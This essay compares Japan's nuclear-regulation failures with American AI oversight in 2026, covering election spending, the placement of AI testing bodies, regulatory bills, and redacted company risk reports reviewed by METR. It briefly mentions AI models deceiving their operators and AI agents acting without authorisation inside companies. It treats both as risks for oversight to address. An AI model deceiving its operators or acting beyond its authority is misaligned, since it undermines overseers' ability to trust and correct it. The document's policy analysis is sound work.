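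A Gallup poll cited by NOTUS found that 80 per cent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. Nobody campaigns against safety as such, so the figure is weak evidence of which rules people would accept. Dreksler and colleagues found strong support for regulation but little faith in regulators. In 2023, 63 per cent of Americans thought that government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough.

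These surveys cannot show whether an advertisement works. To find that out, researchers would have to show it to some people chosen at random, show the others something unrelated, and compare the two groups' opinions right afterward and again some weeks later. Campaign totals measure only how much effort went into a campaign. Votes are a better measure of its effect, but many things besides advertisements influence them.

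### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) takes the count from CNBC.

Ohio held 21 of the votes. Granville, Piqua and three other places banned all data centres, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Illinois held seven votes, some of which were only advisory.

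The tally of local votes exaggerates how united the country is. A measure usually reaches a local ballot because somebody nearby is angry enough to put it there, so the 41 places were not a representative sample of American towns. Still, national polls point the same way. Ohio was also one of the first three states in Build American AI's campaign, and the industry lost every local vote there. Without an earlier Ohio poll for comparison, we can't tell from the losses whether the advertising had no effect or too little. The campaign also had to compete with advertisements against technology companies or data centres, which Democrats ran in more than 130 federal and state governors' races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

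### How the campaign groups fared

The candidates' races are harder to interpret because Democrats flipped more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Any group that opposed Republicans, whatever its reasons, would have looked effective that night.

The AI super PAC Leading the Future made its biggest bet of the general election on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as the only competitive race the group entered, while Gage counts three, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and says the group lost all of them.

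Gage also lists results for some of the candidates backed by the two main networks. The results show a clear pattern when sorted by party, leaving out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 4 lost, 1 won |
| Total | 5 of 5 won | 1 of 8 won |

A candidate's party predicts the result better than who backs the candidate. In Florida's 25th district, the Leading the Future network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by the Public First network.

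The populist groups' record has the same weakness. Gage reports that they went "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted. That counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him, and most of the others were Republicans too. A group can also improve its score by choosing its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Its spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent, but the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

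In a forecast before the election, Brad Carson, the founder of Public First, told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85 per cent of public sentiment, while the other had $100 million and 15 per cent. The election did not test this forecast, because the industry's super PACs spent less than their opponents. By 6 November, according to Gage's figures, they had spent $27.9 million on federal races, while super PACs favouring safety or attacking the industry had spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

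It had pulled back months earlier. By Sledge's count, the two main networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation running for Congress in New York. Bores lost in June. Leading the Future did not celebrate, and a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused his defeat. The same month, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a race for the Utah state Senate while attacking AI money. By the end of October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

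Writers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. His view is consistent with the exit poll, because a voter can call an issue a major factor and still choose the party she would have chosen anyway. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so we can't use it to distinguish voters' fear of losing their jobs from their fear of higher bills.

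### Why Tokyo was easier

Most visitors to the 1955 Tokyo exhibition arrived hopeful about atomic energy, whereas a television advertisement in Ohio also reaches the neighbour who has just signed a petition.

The promoters of the Tokyo exhibition also asked less of their audience, since nobody at Hibiya Park had to accept a reactor near home. The American campaigns of 2026 are closer to the Japanese power companies' later search for sites, when general support for nuclear power did little to help a company get land in a particular village. Data centres have made AI a local issue, involving water supplies and planning applications, before its promoters have won the general goodwill that nuclear power's promoters had in Japan.

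Unlike the people behind the nuclear campaign of 1955, promoters of AI also face organised opponents with money. American voters heard from both sides throughout 2026.

Politicians also noticed the result. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less now. Hashim also thinks a law that sets tough safety standards and requires testing of the most powerful models has become much more likely in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it.

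## Which lessons from Japan apply to the oversight of AI?

The lesson that applies most directly to AI is about where in government safety inspectors and testers work. Japan's nuclear inspectors worked for the ministry that promoted reactors, and several governments have placed their AI testers in departments that promote AI. Japan's experience with promises of complete safety applies less directly, because the leading AI companies say openly that their products could cause a catastrophe.

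One cause of weak oversight in Japan is absent in the United States. Japanese towns had accepted reactors because they were promised that the reactors were safe, and officials feared losing that acceptance if they admitted a weakness. Americans never accepted AI because of such a promise, so their officials have less to lose by admitting a danger. If American oversight turns out to be weak, it will have to be for another reason, such as the industry's money or competition with China.

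### Where the AI testers work

| Body | Where the government put it | How the same department promotes AI | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Commerce Department | Promotes exports of American AI | Tests models that companies offer |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Encourages AI use and data-centre building | Tests models that companies offer |
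| Japan: AI Safety Institute | An agency that answers to METI | Subsidises computing for Japanese developers | Writes guidance |
| European Union: AI Office | The European Commission's digital policy department | Supports AI research and computing centres | Can demand information, test models and seek fines |

Japan put its AI safety institute under METI, the same ministry that housed NISA. But the Japanese, British and American institutes cannot license or ban a model, so they do not face NISA's choice between ordering an expensive upgrade and letting the company put it off. The EU's arrangement is closer to Japan's old nuclear oversight, because the European Commission both promotes AI and enforces the law on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 delayed the Commission's enforcement powers over the largest models until August 2026, so there is little enforcement record to judge.

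A tester without legal powers can still influence a company by publishing its findings, but the US centre for AI safety has stopped publishing them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre has no permanent leader and is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By April 2026, the industry's main super PAC had raised 14 times the centre's annual allocation. The government hired a director that month and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

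The centre is also moving closer to the people who promote AI. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites another news outlet, the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director. Kratsios is the president's science adviser and one of the three officials who introduced the AI Action Plan. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but having a powerful minister above it did not make NISA stricter.

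Japan's arrangement was harder to change than the American one. A law put NISA inside METI, so only the Diet could take it out. The American reporting lines are informal, so a new president could undo them quickly, but their informality also means that nobody has had to defend them in a public debate.

### Three bills that would create a regulator

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by December 2026 for regulating the most advanced AI models. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

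| Bill | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Mandatory safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability when a model takes unintended actions against outsiders |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
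| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would place the regulator inside a department that promotes the industry, as NISA was. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, so the new regulator would answer to the same secretary as the officials running that programme. Under the SAFE AI Act the secretary would decide whether to block a model, much as METI's minister signed reactor licences. Japanese law required the minister to put safety first, but NISA still let TEPCO postpone its earthquake reports. Congress could instead follow what it did in 1974, when it took nuclear regulation away from the agency that promoted reactors and gave it to an independent commission.

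Separating a regulator from the agencies that promote an industry solves only part of the problem. Japan's present nuclear regulator is separate from those agencies, yet it accepted falsified earthquake data from Chubu Electric because it relied on the company's calculations. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three on this point, because government staff would test models themselves, including models that a company uses only internally. But people who work inside a company every day can grow sympathetic to it, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, limits how long each one stays.

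The wording of a bill can also mix promotion with safety. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, he said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most politicians would say something similar, and a sponsor's speech is not law. But if the law made US leadership in AI one of the regulator's duties, a company could argue that a strict rule conflicted with that duty.

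Hashim and colleagues think the biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is time. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. One outside assessment found that a leading company, Anthropic, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace merely held steady, the wait would allow:

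18 months × 2 = 36 months of progress at the earlier pace

Japan's regulators had decades to notice that Fukushima Daiichi was too low to be safe from a large tsunami. AI regulators may have less time, because a rule that takes two years to write might describe models that nobody uses any more.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The American government already reviews some models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access up to 30 days early. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for resting on broad presidential discretion and avoiding the usual rulemaking process. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) reports that officials finished the framework in early August but declined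 to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

The scheme is less voluntary than its name suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let the company restore them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode "chaotic". According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, export law was a strained basis for the action, partly because Trump's own officials had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

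NISA was too lenient with companies, whereas in June American officials acted abruptly against one. An unpublished standard makes both failings possible. Outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because officials favoured its maker, and a company whose model fails can't easily show a court that officials treated it unfairly. The June episode gives some support to a warning from the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing, that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for whoever is in office.

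The institute's alternative is voluntary testing, in which companies share new models with the government a few weeks before release. Japan relied on voluntary measures against severe accidents from 1992, and TEPCO stopped adding them in 2002. AI companies may behave better, but Japan's experience is a reason to ask what they will do when a further measure becomes expensive.

Publishing a standard also lets people find its flaws. A standard might, for example, cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* explains why this would work only as a first filter. Computing power is easy to measure before training starts, but a company can stay just below the limit, better methods need less computing power to produce the same abilities, and cheap further training can give a finished model new ones.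 TEPCO's 5.7-metre design height for tsunamis had a similar fault, because a plant could meet it and still be in danger.

### Does admitting danger remove the trap?

Japanese companies could not add a safeguard without implying that the plant had been unsafe before. AI companies can do this more easily, partly because their products change often. A reactor stays in the same place for 40 years, so a new sea wall raises questions about the years without one. When an AI company adds a safeguard to a new model, it can say that the model needs more protection because it is more capable.

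Companies have also held models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the report, OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. No Japanese power company is known to have announced before 2011 that a finished reactor was too dangerous to start. But withdrawing a model that customers depend on is harder than shelving one before release, and it is more like a costly upgrade to a running plant. A company may also keep using a shelved model internally.

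A promise of "low risk" could recreate part of the trap. The word has no agreed meaning, and small risks add up. Suppose that "low" meant a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster from each new model, and that six companies each released four models a year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be:

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21, or about one in five

Nobody has shown that the real figure is close to this. But if a company describes a risk only as "low", readers cannot tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission never endorsed a numerical safety goal, partly because experts feared the reaction to any number above zero. AI companies could face similar pressure to stay vague.

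Several AI companies have published policies that commit them to extra precautions once their models reach a certain level of ability. These policies also give a company an incentive to conclude that a model close to that level has not reached it.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a useful test because outsiders compared the public version with a fuller private one. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which its writers thought was more likely too high than too low, but they also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

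Both versions could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public version would probably have imagined a wider gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

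The comparison with TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate is limited, because the Japanese public learned of that estimate only after the accident, whereas Anthropic gave its private report to an outside critic, who published the disagreement within about three months. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

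Where Anthropic made that announcement may matter too. TEPCO feared that admitting a weakness would help its opponents in court. But investors can sue an American company that is selling shares to the public if it leaves out a serious risk. This gives the company a legal reason to disclose risks, whereas TEPCO's lawyers saw no such reason. People who sue over harm from AI could still quote the same admissions.

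### What METR saw and what the public saw

METR's access was unusually good. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. The IAEA's reviewers had far less information when they praised NISA in 2007. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone decided what to conclude.

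METR estimated that Anthropic's speed of progress had doubled. Its evaluators did not all agree, and they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Test scores alone gave a speed-up of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the evaluators relied a good deal on other evidence.

Most readers will never see that evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

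Anthropic may well be sincere about its reason for secrecy, though the secrecy would also protect its lead over competitors. Even well-intentioned secrecy can keep a safety measure from the people who need it, as the secret American rules for nuclear plants after September 2001 may have done in Japan.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also studied the danger of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the subject was different and may have involved fewer trade secrets.

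METR had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic before the August report. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the company's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude. An evaluator that keeps criticising the company that invites it in is behaving more independently than the NSC did with NISA, but the company can stop inviting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena the whole assessment. This would be similar to the Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, using its legal powers on NISA, except that Congress would be acting before an accident.

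### The IAEA's two missions

People who want an international AI agency often point to the IAEA, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did before the US Senate in May 2023. The IAEA has a dual mandate of its own, to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. In *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) ask what AI governance could learn from it.

The combination helped create the agency, because countries without nuclear technology had more reason to accept inspections if they got something in return. A similar bargain could offer poorer countries access to AI in exchange for accepting checks. However, Law and Ho cite a 2009 study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Sharing AI could likewise spread dangerous abilities along with useful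 ones.

METI's dual mandate is a poor guide to the IAEA's because METI was responsible for the safety of Japan's nuclear plants, while the IAEA inspects for diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's standards on reactor safety are mostly advice, so Japan's NSC broke no rule when it shelved the agency's evacuation zones in 2006. An international AI body modelled on the IAEA might therefore detect forbidden military uses but have no power over an unsafe commercial model.

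In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns against simple analogies. She writes that Atoms for Peace was partly meant to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks. She also argues that governments that write the rules for a technology are often claiming leadership of it, which fits the American habit of discussing AI safety and the race with China together. The IAEA, she notes, got the tools that states would agree to, not the most foolproof ones, and creating the agency took more than a decade after the war.

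Her article describes two common objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. The first is that governments controlled the dangerous parts of nuclear technology in the 1950s, while companies lead the development of AI. The second is that Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon could do, while no comparable event has shown what an AI catastrophe could do. These objections apply more to weapons than to Japan's reactors, which private companies owned. In 1960 nobody had seen a meltdown at a large Japanese plant either. A stronger objection to using Japan as a guide to AI is that engineers understood quite well how a reactor fails without cooling, and a regulator could have ordered watertight doors. AI researchers do not yet have an equally dependable remedy for a model that deceives its operators.

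### Can fear do as much damage as optimism?

Promoters of AI conclude instead from nuclear history that accidents and fear can ruin a useful technology. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) makes this argument by pointing out that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It also cites a statistical analysis that associated the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide.

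The accident probably did not cause all of that fall. American power companies had already sharply cut orders for new reactors after 1974, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Japan's experience suggests that a technology can regain public support, since by 2023 about half the public wanted idle reactors to restart. But most of the fleet stood idle for more than a decade, a heavy loss for the industry and for a country that has to import fuel.

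The argument is as much a reason for oversight as against it. Its supporters want the government to keep its testing experts and collect reports of AI incidents, so that small failures do not turn into a large one. TEPCO would have been far better off with a regulator that forced it to protect its generators. The argument's supporters also expected a disaster to turn the public against the technology. For AI, this already looks doubtful, because Americans turned against data centres over their electricity use, water use and noise.

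Fear can also lead regulators to make bad decisions. Some people near Fukushima Daiichi had to leave, but moving frail patients in a hurry was itself dangerous. Japan's new regulator then kept some unnecessary rules, apparently because relaxing them would have made it look captured by the industry. An AI regulator created during a public backlash could make the same mistake, for instance by banning a medical system that made errors less often than doctors.

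Companies can also benefit from talking about danger, because calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power. They may also hope to write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. This is a good reason to judge companies by the rules they propose for themselves, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's warnings are insincere.

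In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts how the AI industry might capture its regulators. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews recorded the experts' concerns but could not measure how often such influence occurred. Since then the industry has funded election campaigns, a company has drafted a bill to regulate itself, and evaluators have had to leave out their best evidence at a company's request. Each of these events fits one of the experts' concerns, though none by itself proves capture.

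### Safeguards, and the evidence for each

**The AI regulator should be outside any department that promotes AI.** Japan's nuclear regulator became stricter after it left METI, but its legal powers and public opinion also changed, so the evidence that the move made it stricter is only moderately strong. Congress could do this by amending any of the three bills to put the regulator in an independent commission instead of the Commerce Department.

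**The regulator should be able to run its own tests without warning.** This is among the best-supported lessons. The staff who falsified data at Hamaoka reportedly feared such checks most. An AI regulator could choose a few of a company's claims at random and check them on the actual model, including versions used only inside the company.

**The government should choose the companies' auditors, or at least make the auditors report to the regulator.** In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with a White House task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The informant in TEPCO's inspection scandal alleged that a contractor's staff had to sign a misleading report.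 An auditor is open to the same pressure if its client can replace it.

**The regulator should have the power to require upgrades to models already in use.** Japan's regulator lacked this power over reactors until 2012. The seven years of waterproofing after the flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in France show what it can achieve. Upgrading a model that runs on the company's own computers can be quick and cheap. But once a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so the regulator would have to check the model before release.

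**AI companies should publish an estimate and its range, not just which side of a threshold it falls on.** If Anthropic had written "about 2, and possibly more" in August, METR's review would have contained less new information. The Japanese evidence for this lesson is indirect. Outsiders could not question how TEPCO interpreted its tsunami estimates, because they had not seen them.

**A public body should be able to read what the company redacts.** Some of NAIIC's most damaging findings came from documents it obtained after NISA had failed to hand them over. For AI, a regulator or congressional committee could read the full evidence in confidence and then tell the public whether it supports the conclusion. METR already publishes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the regulator or committee would know what to ask for.

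**An AI regulator should protect informants and not send their complaints straight back to the company.** Outside informants exposed TEPCO's false inspection records and Chubu's false earthquake data, which official reviewers had missed for years. Complaints inside Chubu had achieved nothing. Workers in Japan's nuclear industry used a formal channel to the regulator once they had one, so an AI regulator could expect reports too.

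**Companies should have to report incidents, and somebody should have to act on the reports.** The original FRONTIER Act included incident reporting, and Just Security's article proposes a central system. Reports alone would not be enough, because before 2011 incidents at foreign nuclear plants usually led to no action in Japan. A regulator could be required to state publicly, within a fixed time after each serious report, what it had changed or why it had changed nothing.
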